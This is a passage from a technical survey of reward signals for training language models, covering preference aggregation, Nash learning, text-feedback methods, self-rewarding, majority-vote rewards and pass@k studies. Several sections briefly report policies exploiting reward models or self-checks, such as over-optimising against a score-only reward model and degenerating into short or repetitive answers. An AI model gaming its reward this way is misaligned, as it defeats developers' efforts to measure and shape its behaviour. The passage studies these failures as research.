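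To see whether labellers have this preference, the team used Gemini 2.0 Pro in place of a human. For each of 50 maths and reasoning questions, Gemini chose between two correct answers, one with backtracking and one without. It chose the direct answer in a substantial majority of cases, both with Ouyang and colleagues' labelling instructions and with a brief request for the better response. Because both answers were always correct, the test measured only the drawbacks of backtracking. Gemini would presumably have preferred backtracking in pairs where it had fixed an error, and human labellers might choose it more often than Gemini did.

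Zhao and colleagues suggest telling labellers to declare a tie unless one answer is much better. In the backtracking example, labellers would then declare a tie on the 80% of problems both styles solve, and backtracking would win the remaining comparisons by 15 to 0. This works when an answer either succeeds or fails, but less well for tasks like planning a trip, where success comes in degrees.

A more general remedy is to collect some numerical scores alongside the rankings. Zhao and colleagues cite a result from voting theory showing that this can keep quality within a constant factor of the best possible, with a number of scores that grows only with the square of the logarithm of $m$. The scores have to reflect true quality, and how to get such scores from people is still an open question.

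A single score therefore prevents this kind of loss. *EVOLM* lists scalar reward models among the sources of a ceiling, but this ceiling comes from the rankings used to train most of them, and a reward model trained on accurate scores would not have it.

### One score for people who disagree

Zhao and colleagues' labeller has one consistent set of opinions, but real preference data comes from many people. The reward model's input usually doesn't include who gave each label. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but is missing from that input.

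One example is a chatbot that advises high-school students on applying to college. Some answers mention the Pell Grant, US government aid for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users come from high-income families and find this information a slight nuisance, so its value is −1 point for them and 20 points for everyone else. Mentioning the grant is then worth 3.2 points on average. But it loses 80% of comparisons, so a reward model fitted to them scores it 1.39 points below an answer that leaves it out. Training with that reward model makes the chatbot less likely to mention the grant.

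Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that standard reward-model training combines people's preferences by a voting rule called the Borda count. Given enough labels on randomly chosen pairs, it ranks each answer $a$ by

$$\mathrm{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{b} p(a,b)$$

where $N$ is the number of possible answers and $p(a,b)$ is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers $a$ to $b$. The sum counts wins and ignores how much each win matters. They also prove that no algorithm can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

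The Borda count also gives labellers a reason to lie. A labeller who wants answer A to come first can rank its closest rival last, even if they think the rival is second best.

Disagreement causes problems when some answers divide people more than others, as the grant information does. If opinions instead vary independently and with the same distribution for every answer, the reward model's ranking matches the ranking by average opinion under mild conditions.

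### A range of scores

A reward model can instead predict a range of scores for each answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on an equal mix of Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness labels. The reward model's input didn't include which criterion each label was based on, so the criterion was the hidden context.

Reward models then received pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, which are meant to trick a model into doing something harmful. One answer in each pair was safe and the other was harmful. The last column of the table shows how often the reward model agreed with people about which answer to a harmless prompt was more helpful.

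| Reward model | Labels | Preferred the harmful answer | Agreed on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single score | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single score | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Range of scores, ranked by average | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Range of scores, ranked by low end | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Ranking answers by the low end of their score range lowers the score of any answer that is very good by one criterion and very bad by the other. It roughly halved how often the reward model ranked harmful answers higher, but lowered agreement on helpfulness by 2 points. These results are for the reward model only, and a policy trained on its rankings might behave differently.

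Such caution could help or harm the students who need the grant. If leaving the grant out is worth 0 to everyone and the worst case for mentioning it is −1, a cautious reward model scores leaving it out higher. If leaving it out is worth −20 to low-income students and mentioning it is worth 0 to them, the model scores mentioning it higher. Both cases produce the same comparisons, so a developer can't tell from the labels which applies.

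### Preferences that go in a circle

Groups of people can also have preferences that no set of scores can represent, even when each person's own ranking is consistent. Suppose 36% of people rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, 32% rank them B, C, A, and the remaining 32% rank them C, A, B. Then 68% prefer A to B, 68% prefer B to C, and 64% prefer C to A. To match these majorities, A would need a higher score than B, B a higher score than C, and C a higher score than A, which is impossible.

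A scalar reward model fitted to these labels gives A the highest score, because A wins slightly more comparisons overall. With a weak enough KL penalty, the trained policy almost always answers A, although 64% of people prefer C to A. If the group that ranks them B, C, A had the 36% share instead, the policy would switch to B.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) calls the exclusion of such cycles a decisive disadvantage of score-based models. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, avoid it by dropping the score. They train a preference model that reads both answers together and estimates the probability $P(y \succ y' \mid x)$ that a random person prefers $y$ to $y'$. It can represent a cycle because it never has to place answers on one scale. The aim of training is then

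$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\; P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

This is the policy with the highest win rate against its toughest opponent. It is a Nash equilibrium, and no other policy beats it more than half the time.

In the example, the equilibrium policy answers A 36% of the time, B 28% and C 36%. Against a policy that always answers A, it ties when it answers A, wins 32% of the time when it answers B, and wins 64% of the time when it answers C. Counting a tie as half a win, its average win rate is $0.36 \times 0.5 + 0.28 \times 0.32 + 0.36 \times 0.64 = 0.5$. It also averages 0.5 against a policy that always answers B or one that always answers C. If the B, C, A group had the 36% share instead, the probability of B would rise to 36% and that of C would fall to 28%, a much smaller change than the scalar model's switch from always answering A to always answering B.

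To approximate the equilibrium, Munos and colleagues generate one answer from the current policy and another from a mixture of the current policy and the starting model. The reward for the first answer is the estimated probability that people prefer it to the second.

On a summarisation task judged by PaLM 2 Large, the best version won 59.8% of comparisons against a policy trained with an ordinary reward model. Versions with other mixtures won between 28% and 56%. Munos and colleagues say the experiment was not meant to show that their method is superior. They did not tune the settings carefully, and the two approaches relied on different learned models, whose quality could also explain the result.

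*Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proves that plain self-play, in which the policy competes only with itself, converges under certain conditions. It also finds that this method may be unstable and proposes a modified version to fix the problem.

Learning directly from comparisons solves the problem of cycles but not the problem of size. With only two answers and an 80% majority against mentioning the grant, the Nash equilibrium is never to mention it. In the 60/40 example, the equilibrium is always to use A. Zhao and colleagues' theorem applies here too, because it covers any algorithm that learns only from preferences.

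### Words instead of a number

A preference label carries at most one bit of information, and a score from 0 to 9 carries at most about 3.3 bits. Unlike either of these, a written comment can identify a specific error, such as leaving Jane out of a word problem about apples. It can also distinguish a fatal flaw from a cosmetic one, or point out that some readers need information that others don't.

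*Critique-GRPO* (2025) offers a theoretical argument that learning from critiques is no harder than learning from binary rewards. The argument assumes that a critique reveals at least as much as the reward would, and this assumption fails if the critic is wrong.

Written critiques are hard to use for training. A model can usually improve an answer after reading a critique, but users want a good answer the first time, without one. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore looked for ways to improve the first attempt. Llama 3.1 8B, the model they were training, answered a question, read a critique from the much larger Qwen3 235B, and tried again.

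One method, self-distillation, trains the model to produce its improved second answer when it sees only the original question. Each second answer's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of the first answers. If two of eight first answers are correct and all eight second answers are, every second answer gets an advantage of 0.75. GRPO would normally compare the second answers with one another, which would give each an advantage of zero. The other method trains the model to predict the critique as well as to answer the question.

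| Task | GRPO, reward only | GRPO, critique between attempts | Self-distillation | Predicting critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles) | 0.373 | 0.352 | 0.802 | 0.880 |
| Shortest Path (puzzles) | 0.385 | 0.384 | 0.830 | 0.905 |
| MATH500 (competition maths) | 0.526 | 0.523 | 0.548 | 0.567 |
| LitBench (stories, out of 10) | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |

The new methods produced large gains on puzzles similar to the training data and modest gains on maths. All figures are for first attempts without a critique, and the maths results come from training on one of two datasets. Showing critiques to the model during ordinary GRPO did not help on these tasks, although it raised the score on another puzzle from 0.125 to 0.950.

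Song and colleagues also replaced each critique with a sentence stating only whether the answer was correct. Self-distillation then worked less well, so the content of the critiques mattered. But the critic was about thirty times the size of the policy, and its critiques may have contained knowledge that the policy lacked. Replacing them would have removed that knowledge too, so the experiment can't show how much of the benefit came from richer feedback rather than a stronger teacher.

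### Feedback without a stronger teacher

Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, used feedback that needs no stronger model, such as the error message from a program that crashed. The policy first writes an answer, then rereads it with the feedback $f$ in its prompt. It doesn't write a new answer. Instead, the method compares the probability of each token $y_t$ with and without the feedback:

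$$\hat{A}_t = \log\frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, f, y_{<t})}{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

In one example, a user asks for a function that returns all numbers from 1 to n. The model includes n, and the feedback is "Don't include n." If a token that adds the last number had a probability of 0.9 before the feedback and 0.1 after it, its advantage would be −2.2. Tokens that the feedback doesn't affect get an advantage near zero. GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so it also lowers the probability of the correct parts of a failed program.

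On LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 scored 48.8% when trained with the method and 41.2% with an improved version of GRPO. The method also reached GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many generated answers.

Some of the advantage probably comes from correcting individual tokens rather than from the extra information in the feedback. In tests with only a numerical reward, Hübotter and colleagues gave the model one of its own successful attempts at the same question as feedback. Models trained this way averaged 70.2%, compared with 66.6% for GRPO, though GRPO did better on biology questions. The gains on programming grew with model size, presumably because the method depends on how well the model can identify its mistake after reading the feedback.

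### Fewer judgements from experts

Written feedback could also reduce the number of expert judgements a developer needs. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) had Qwen3-8B write short stories and Claude Haiku 4.5 plan alignment research experiments. Stronger Claude models stood in for the expert, writing a detailed assessment of each answer before scoring it.

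Training directly on the expert's scores took on the order of 100,000 judgements and raised the average score by 39 points out of 100 for stories and 18 for research plans. Ye and Benton treated this as the best achievable result. They then trained a cheaper reward model to imitate the expert's written assessments. They built it from the same base model as the policy and updated it with new assessments as the policy changed.

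For stories, training the reward model on the expert's guidance recovered all of the improvement with a third as many expert judgements, and about 80% of it with up to 20 times fewer. For research plans, it recovered all of the improvement with a tenth as many. Putting the guidance in the reward model's prompt instead used up to 50 times fewer judgements, but recovered at most about 35% of the improvement. For research plans, it did no better than the original prompt.

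A reward model trained only on the expert's scores did much worse than the version that recovered the full improvement, although it had as many judgements. The story-writing policy over-optimised against it within 200 steps of every update. A reward model trained only on the expert's comments did as well as one trained on both comments and scores.

However, the reward models differed in more than the feedback they were trained on. The one trained on scores predicted a number directly, while the others wrote an assessment first, which might explain some of their robustness. Ye and Benton also ran each method only once or twice, with a language model in place of a human expert. They counted judgements rather than hours, and a threefold reduction in judgements would save no time if a person took more than three times as long to write a critique as to give a score.

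### Reasoning before the score

The reward models that wrote assessments in Ye and Benton's experiment are generative reward models. These reason in text, for instance by checking each step of a solution, before they give a score or pick a winner. Liu et al. and Raychev et al. tested reasoning judges of the same kind.

Writing out the reasoning gives the reward model more computation and lets it use criteria it would struggle to apply all at once. It may also make the score more accurate, although the two teams reached different conclusions about whether it produces better policies. But policy training normally uses only the score, not the reasoning. If one answer to the apple problem miscounts the apples and another leaves out Jane, and both get 3 out of 10, training treats them the same.

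Developers' own training methods also mostly end in a number or a ranking. Hübotter and colleagues cite work on DeepSeek, Kimi and Olmo models from 2025 as evidence that reinforcement learning has greatly improved reasoning, especially where a program can check the answer. Ye and Benton list Kimi K2 among the systems that use rubrics to improve a model's judgements, and the scores it assigns, on tasks that can't be checked this way. The Olmo 3 team's preference pairs showed only which of two responses ranked higher.

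In Hübotter and colleagues' method, by contrast, the policy takes the feedback itself as input, so the words can change the probability of each token. Song and colleagues' self-distillation combines the two approaches. The policy receives the critique before its second attempt, but a numerical reward still determines how strongly it learns from the result.

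## Rewards without an outside judge, and the limits of the pretrained model

Annotators, judge models and reward models all make errors that a policy can learn to exploit, so a developer might have the policy reward itself instead. Internal Coherence Maximization obtained useful labels from a pretrained model alone. If a model's judgement improved as it trained, it could in principle keep giving itself better rewards. It would still depend on what it had learned before post-training, which may limit how far it can improve.

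### A model that grades its own answers

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had a single model, Llama 2 70B, both write answers and grade them. They wanted to remove the limits set by the competence of the people who give preferences and by a reward model that stays frozen while the policy changes.

The model still needed some human data to begin with. To create M1, the team fine-tuned it on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 grading examples, all with grades that matched human rankings. In each later round, the current model wrote four answers to each new prompt and graded every answer three times on a five-point scale. Each preference pair ranked the answer with the highest average grade above the one with the lowest, and prompts where these averages tied produced no pair. DPO training on M1's 3,964 pairs produced M2, and training M2 on its own 6,942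 pairs produced M3.

| | Fine-tuned on human answers only | M1 | M2 | M3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with human rankings of pairs | 65.1% | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Wins against GPT-4 Turbo, judged by GPT-4 | – | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| MT-Bench: maths, code and reasoning (out of 10) | 3.93 | 3.83 | 4.05 | 4.17 |
| MT-Bench: other subjects (out of 10) | 8.60 | 8.55 | 8.79 | 9.10 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 50.7 | 60.3 | 59.3 | 57.7 |

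The model became a slightly better judge without seeing any more examples of grading, which a frozen reward model cannot do. But most of the improvement came from the grading examples filtered by human rankings, which raised agreement by 13.6 points, while the two rounds of self-training added 3.0. The team also relied on an outside model, using Claude 2's comparisons to decide when to stop each round.

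The win rates probably overstate the gains, because M3's answers were 2.3 times as long as M1's and judge models tend to rate longer answers higher. In a blind test on 50 prompts, the researchers also preferred the later versions, so the improvement was probably not all due to how GPT-4 rates answers.

Maths and logical reasoning improved least, and the GSM8K score fell in both rounds of self-training. Yuan and colleagues conclude that their method mainly helps a model use knowledge it already has, though they note that few of their starting prompts involved reasoning. They expected the effect to level off eventually but stopped at M3, so the experiment can't show how much further self-training could improve the model.

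Later systems also have the model write the questions. In *Self-Questioning Language Models* (Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025), the only input is a prompt naming a topic, such as algebra word problems. The model acts as both a proposer, which writes questions, and a solver, which answers them. The proposer earns a reward when the solver's attempts partly agree, since complete agreement suggests that the question is too easy and complete disagreement suggests that it is too hard. Training the solver also requires a reward, but nobody has checked the answers to these questions.

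### Rewards from confidence and agreement

One option is to reward confidence. In *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025), van Niekerk, Vukovic and colleagues measure it by the gap between the model's two most likely choices for each token of the final answer:

$$c = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\Big(p_i^{(1)} - p_i^{(2)}\Big)$$

Here $M$ is the number of tokens in the answer, and $p_i^{(1)}$ and $p_i^{(2)}$ are the highest and second-highest probabilities at position $i$. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.05 give a confidence of 0.85, while 0.4 and 0.35 give 0.05. The team generated ten solutions to each problem, ranked them by confidence, and trained a reward model and then a policy on the rankings.

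This raised the GSM8K accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 53.7% to 58.6%, and of the smaller Gemma 2 model from 85.6% to 88.1%. But generating ten solutions and choosing the one with the highest confidence gave 58.5% for Qwen and 89.2% for Gemma without any training. The training mostly taught the models to produce in one attempt answers they could already find in ten. It also slightly lowered the Qwen model's accuracy on a second set of arithmetic problems, and a version that used DPO made both models worse on GSM8K.

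The other common reward is agreement. The policy answers a question $N$ times, and the reward for attempt $i$ depends on whether its final answer $a_i$ is the most common one:

$$r_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a_i \text{ is the most common of } a_1,\dots,a_N \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If five of eight attempts at the apple problem give 3 and three give 4, the five that give 3 earn the reward, even if the correct answer is 4.

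Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues used majority voting to reward the solver on maths questions. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model improved from 79.1% to 94.8% on three-digit multiplication and from 44.0% to 60.0% on linear equations. A control that rewarded only the format of the answer reached 82.6% and 55.3%. Better formatting could therefore account for about a fifth of the gain on multiplication and about 70% of the gain on equations.

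### What majority voting converges to

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, analyse what happens when a policy keeps training on its own majority vote. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.) Let $p_k$ be the probability that the policy gives the majority answer at round $k$. If each round fully optimises the usual objective, reward minus a KL penalty for moving away from the previous policy, then

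$$p_{k+1} = \frac{p_k\,e^{1/\beta}}{p_k\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p_k}$$

The odds of the majority answer grow by a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$ every round. By the theorem, if the majority answer never changes and training always makes it more likely, $p_k$ approaches 1. The policy ends up giving only the answer that was most popular at the start, a result He and colleagues call sharpening. They extend the analysis to confidence rewards. Real training takes only a small step each round, so the formula gives an upper limit on how fast the odds grow. Even under the theorem's assumptions, $p_k$ could keep rising but level off below 1.

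Suppose $\beta = 1$ and the policy makes enough attempts that its most likely answer wins the vote. The table shows the probability of a correct answer for three starting points.

| Round | 60% right, 40% one wrong answer | 40% right, 60% one wrong answer | 40% right, 10% each for six wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 40% | 40% |
| 1 | 80% | 20% | 64% |
| 2 | 92% | 8% | 83% |
| 3 | 97% | 3% | 93% |

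A model that is right 40% of the time improves if its mistakes are scattered across different answers, but gets worse if they all give the same wrong answer. The distinction between independent and shared errors applies here too, with one model's own attempts as the panel. The vote is less reliable with fewer attempts. In the first column, it is right about 71% of the time with eight attempts per question and ties broken at random, compared with about 95% with 64 attempts.

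Suppose 70% of a developer's questions are like the first column and 30% like the second. Accuracy starts at 54% and approaches 70%, the score the starting model would get by taking a majority vote on each question. If the proportions were reversed, accuracy would fall from 46% to 30%. Under these assumptions, training can't raise accuracy above that of the starting model's majority vote. It lets the policy perform at that level without making many attempts at each question, but it can't correct a mistake when the wrong answer is the model's most common one.

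### Why the gains reverse

In practice, the policy often gets worse instead of levelling off. He et al. trained the pretrained version of Qwen3 1.7B on about 17,000 maths problems, using majority vote as the reward. At first, the model did as well on three competition tests as one trained on the correct answers. Later, its majority-vote reward kept rising while its test accuracy fell. They tried five self-generated rewards and tuned four training settings, but performance eventually declined with nearly every combination. Even the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

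The theorem explains the early gains better than it explains the collapse. If the majority answers never changed, every problem that began with a correct majority answer would keep it. In some runs, the rewards eventually matched the truth less than 1% of the time, so the majority must have switched to a wrong answer on many problems. One likely reason is that the model uses the same weights for every problem, so training on one changes its answers to others.

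Some confidence rewards failed in other ways. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens favours short answers. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a ten-token answer scores 0.35 and a hundred-token answer scores 0.00003. Policies trained on this reward came to give very short answers. Rewards that averaged the model's certainty over the answer avoided that problem but encouraged repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict.

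He and colleagues trained the model on each of 25 problems separately, rewarding confidence. Its answer switched between right and wrong on only three. On the other 22, it became more confident in the answer it already preferred. Yet training on a problem the model got wrong could still improve its performance on others. In one experiment, the model trained on 32 problems whose majority answers were nearly all wrong, and its scores on two competition tests rose. Learning those answers couldn't have produced the gain. The researchers' explanation is that the training made the model more decisive in general, which helps on new problems where its preferred answer is correct.

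For the same number of training steps, models trained on 32 or 128 problems remained stable, while those trained on 512 or more collapsed. He et al. therefore recommend self-generated rewards for adapting a model to a small set of test questions, where they also found lasting gains, but not for large-scale training.

He and colleagues also propose using the collapse as a measurement. The Model Collapse Step is the training step at which the share of rewards that match the truth falls below 1%. For seven models from three families, it ranged from 14 to 195, and the models that collapsed latest also gained the most from ordinary training on correct answers. The test used less than a fifth as many tokens as the full training runs. It requires correct answers, because its definition compares each self-generated reward with the true one, although He and colleagues say it does not. The sample is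 small, and differences between model families could explain much of the correlation.

### Checking an answer against the question

A model may be able to check an answer it would have trouble finding. In the puzzle Countdown, the player combines given numbers to reach a target. If the numbers are 3, 7 and 9 and the target is 30, finding $3 \times 7 + 9$ may take several attempts, but checking it takes one line of arithmetic. He et al. had two small Qwen3 models solve 4,000 such puzzles and judge whether their own solutions were correct.

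Both models did much better than with a confidence reward. Around step 200, their verdicts became less accurate as the policy began to exploit them. The verdicts' accuracy then recovered and stayed above 50%, while the share of correct solutions kept rising. The method depended heavily on the model's ability to follow the checking instructions. The pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter model improved with only one of two checking prompts, whereas the version trained to follow instructions improved with both, from above 60% accuracy to above 80%.

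He and colleagues call the result preliminary, and it covers a single puzzle with an unusually simple check. It does show that a self-generated reward doesn't have to depend on which answer the model already prefers. A model that checks each step can reject its own most common answer, which a majority vote never does. The advantage may be much smaller for an essay or a medical plan, which are harder to check.

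### Does a correct reward teach anything new?

Verifiable rewards don't reinforce a mistake just because the policy makes it often, since the answer key doesn't depend on the policy's answers. The starting model might still limit what the policy can learn. A policy learns from the solutions it produces, so if it never solves a problem, it has no successful attempt to learn from.

To study this, researchers use pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If it solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, the chance of at least one success is

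$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

A model that solves a problem in 1% of attempts has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256). Suppose a pretrained model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 1% of the time, and after training it solves the first 90% of the time and the second never. Its average pass@1 rises from 15.5% to 45%, but its average pass@256 falls from 96% to 50%.

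Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that trained models did better with one attempt or a few, but the starting models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. This pattern held across several model families in maths, programming and visual reasoning. On one set of science and maths problems, a 32-billion-parameter pretrained model solved about 9% more problems in 128 attempts than its trained version did. On a competition test, the pretrained model could solve nearly all the problems that the trained model could.

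Yue and colleagues also tested whether the trained model's reasoning was new, using only two competition problems. The pretrained model assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, which suggests it might have generated them itself. From this and their other results, they concluded that current training makes existing solutions easier to find but does not add new kinds of reasoning.

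Yue and colleagues also found that training fell far short of using everything the pretrained model could do. With all six reinforcement learning algorithms they tested, the trained policy's pass@1 remained more than 40 points below the pretrained model's pass@256. The policies were therefore limited in large part by the difficulty of making rare successes reliable. Generating 32 attempts per problem during training instead of 8 helped slightly, and Yue and colleagues left open whether a policy given far more training would eventually overtake the pretrained model.

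### Why falling coverage can hide new abilities

A fall in pass@256 shows that a model has lost more solvable problems than it has gained, but it may still have gained some. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, tracked problems that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen maths model had failed in all 256 attempts. The model became able to solve some of them early in training, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number of problems it had previously solved.

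Some of the new successes may have been luck. A model that solves a problem 0.2% of the time has a 60% chance of failing all of its first 256 attempts, and a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in the next 256, even if it learns nothing.

The second experiment by Chen, Zheng and colleagues is stronger evidence. In ordinary training, a problem that the model solves once in eight attempts has an estimated pass@256 of almost 100%. Further training on it can't raise that figure, but can make the model's solutions less varied. The team therefore trained only on problems that the model failed in all eight attempts, and pass@256 rose above the pretrained model's on two difficult tests. The model learns nothing from such problems under GRPO, which subtracts the group's average reward. A method that gives each failed attempt a reward of −1 without subtracting the average can still make those failures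 less likely, which leaves more probability for other outputs, including a rare correct solution.

They developed this into a method that mostly trains on unsolved problems. Its pass@256 on a 2025 competition was 63.3%, compared with 53.3% for the pretrained model and 46.7% for GRPO. The improvement over the pretrained model is three problems out of 30. On the other three tests, the method changed pass@256 by 0.4 points or less, so it was better at preserving the range of problems the model could solve than at extending it. GRPO had the higher pass@1 on some tests.

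*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) reports, from a study of 3,000 prompts, that training was safest when the starting model already produced the correct answer fairly often. The model was most likely to lose the ability to solve problems that it had solved only occasionally before training. The paper proposes keeping the policy close to its starting distribution on those problems and sharpening it on the rest.

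Coverage does not always fall. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed a 1-billion-parameter Olmo model through 13 training checkpoints on GSM8K. Pass@1 rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, and pass@256 from 94.5% to 96.9%. They still interpret the result as sharpening, because the model could solve nearly all the problems before training and because errors in its reasoning became no easier to detect from its internal activations. With pass@256 starting at 94.5%, the test left little room to discover new abilities.

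### Better steps can make longer solutions possible

Improving a familiar skill can make an unfamiliar problem solvable. Suppose a problem takes 50 steps and the model gets each one right 80% of the time, independently of the others. Its chance of solving the whole problem is $0.8^{50}$, or about 1 in 70,000, so 256 attempts will almost certainly fail. If practice on shorter problems raises the accuracy of each step to 95%, the chance rises to 7.7%, and 256 attempts will almost certainly produce a solution. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) explains new abilities this way. The model has learned no new kind of step, but it can now solve problems that it previously couldn't solve in any practical number of attempts.

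Whether this counts as a new ability is partly a matter of definition. The narrower disagreement over evidence is about how often such gains occur and whether losses elsewhere outweigh them. A 2026 survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, calls the debate unresolved and suggests that the answer depends on how close a task is to what the model can already do. On this view, training mainly sharpens existing skills but may produce new behaviour near the edge of the model's competence.

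Go is the best-known case of a program learning far beyond its starting point. In 2017, AlphaGo Zero surpassed human players without learning from records of human games. Yue and colleagues contrast such programs with current language models. A beginner that plays Go against itself still wins about half its games, so it always has successes to learn from, and its opponent improves along with it. A language model attempting a hard proof may fail every time, even though the check is exact, as it was for AlphaZero.

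### Adding what the pretrained model lacks

Demonstrations can supply solutions that the policy would never find by itself. Yue and colleagues compared a Qwen maths model trained by reinforcement learning with one trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model. The model trained by imitation solved more problems than the pretrained model at every number of attempts they tested. Outside supervision therefore extended the range of problems the model could solve, which training with a correct reward alone had not done.

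Hassid, Adi and Schwartz (2026), in *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning*, skipped pretraining and trained models from random weights, using only millions of maths or programming questions with worked solutions. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 43% on a 2024 maths competition, and a 14-billion-parameter model scored 51% on a set of programming problems. Models that had also been pretrained scored 8–20% higher.

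Post-training with enough demonstrations can evidently create abilities as well as bring them out. These models learned a narrow kind of task from data that closely resembled the tests, so a general assistant may still need pretraining. But the result does show that how much the pretrained model limits what can be learned depends on the kind of post-training. A policy that learns only from its own attempts depends on what it can already produce, while one that learns from someone else's solutions has another source of information.

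### People write the checks too

With a verifiable reward, humans don't have to judge the model's outputs, but someone still has to provide the answer key or the tests. Yang and colleagues point out that human influence remains in the target attached to each task. Errors in that target can mislead training, just as an annotator's errors can.

Suppose the answer key for the apple problem lists 4 instead of the correct answer, 3, and six of eight attempts answer 3 while the other two answer 4. Under GRPO, the six correct attempts each get an advantage of −0.58 and the two wrong ones each get +1.73, so training makes the correct answer less likely. If no attempt answers 4, all eight get an advantage of zero and the problem has no effect. As with human labels, scattered errors in a key may do little harm, but a consistent error, such as always leaving out the person who shares the apples, would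 teach the policy the same mistake.

Wrong answer keys also cap the measured score, as noisy test labels do for reward models, and a developer might mistake that cap for a limit of the model.

A correct answer key can also reward bad reasoning, because a model can reach the right number without a valid argument. Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems that the models had solved. At least one solution was sound for 24 of the pretrained model's 25 problems and 23 of the trained model's 25. On a harder competition, at least one solution was sound for five out of six problems for the pretrained model, leaving out one ambiguous case, and four out of six for the trained model.

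Scores also depend on how the grading program reads answers. When Chen, Zheng and colleagues accepted a correct answer in any of the boxes a model used to mark its results, the pretrained model's scores rose on every test. Some of the apparent gain from training therefore comes from better formatting. They suggest that this may also help explain why other researchers have found improvements with very small or faulty training signals. A reward that carries little information about mathematics can still teach a model to put its answer where the program reads it.

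A model that writes its own tests can still be rewarded for wrong answers. For programming, Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues had the proposer write five tests with each question. Accuracy on a separate set of programming problems rose from 32.0% to 39.1%, so the tests were useful on the whole. But if the proposer gets an expected output wrong, the solver is rewarded for reproducing it.

Formal proof checkers, such as the one AlphaProof uses, avoid most of these errors. They verify that a proof derives the formal statement from the accepted axioms, but they can't verify that the statement means what the mathematician intended, so a person still has to check the translation.

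### Telling the two limits apart

When a policy stops improving, a developer can find the cause by changing one part of the training at a time. Suppose a pretrained model solves 30% of a set of problems on the first attempt and 70% within 256 attempts. Training it on majority votes among its own answers raises first-attempt accuracy to 40% before accuracy declines, while training the same model on correct answers raises it to 50%. The self-generated reward was therefore limiting the policy.

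The pretrained model could already solve 70% of the problems with many attempts, which is another 20% of the problems beyond the first 50%. A better algorithm, or more attempts during training, might make the model solve that 20% reliably. For the remaining 30%, the developer could add practice on easier problems or demonstrations from a stronger model. If these raise pass@256 and a correct reward alone did not, the limit was what the pretrained model could find by itself. Starting from a better pretrained model, with the same reward and algorithm, would test the same thing.

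When a model generates its own reward, the limits of the reward are harder to separate from those of the pretrained model, because the same model produces the answers and judges them. A stronger pretrained model may find more good solutions and also recognise them more often. Only a comparison with correct answers then isolates the reward, and for tasks such as essays or long-term advice, a developer can't make that comparison without first finding an evaluator they trust.

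## Proprietary rubrics, a scalar reward model and self-made rubrics tested on one model

EvoLM compares three sources of reward while keeping the rest of the training the same. Li and colleagues trained copies of Qwen3-8B for 500 updates each, using rewards from GPT-4.1's rubrics, the model's own rubrics or a Skywork reward model. The model's own rubrics gave the best results, which Li and colleagues take as support for their claim that external supervision limits how far a model can improve.

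### Rubrics as rewards

A rubric becomes a reward when a judge uses it to score every answer the policy writes during training. Ding, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *EvoRubrics*, give a common form of the calculation. For an answer $a$ and a rubric $R$ with criteria $d_k$ and weights $w_k$,

$$S(a,R) = \frac{\sum_k w_k\,\mathbb{1}[a \text{ meets } d_k]}{\sum_{k:\,w_k>0} w_k}$$

Suppose a medical rubric gives 5 points for telling the user to call an ambulance and 3 for asking about symptoms, and subtracts 4 for a wrong dose. An answer that tells the user to call an ambulance but gets the dose wrong scores $(5-4)/8 = 0.125$.

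A fixed rubric provides no training signal for GRPO once all the answers to a question meet every criterion. Several teams have therefore tried to train the rubric writer alongside the policy.

### Two alternating phases

EvoLM uses the same Qwen3-8B weights to answer questions and to write rubrics, with a different prompt for each. The judge is a smaller, frozen model, Qwen3-1.7B.

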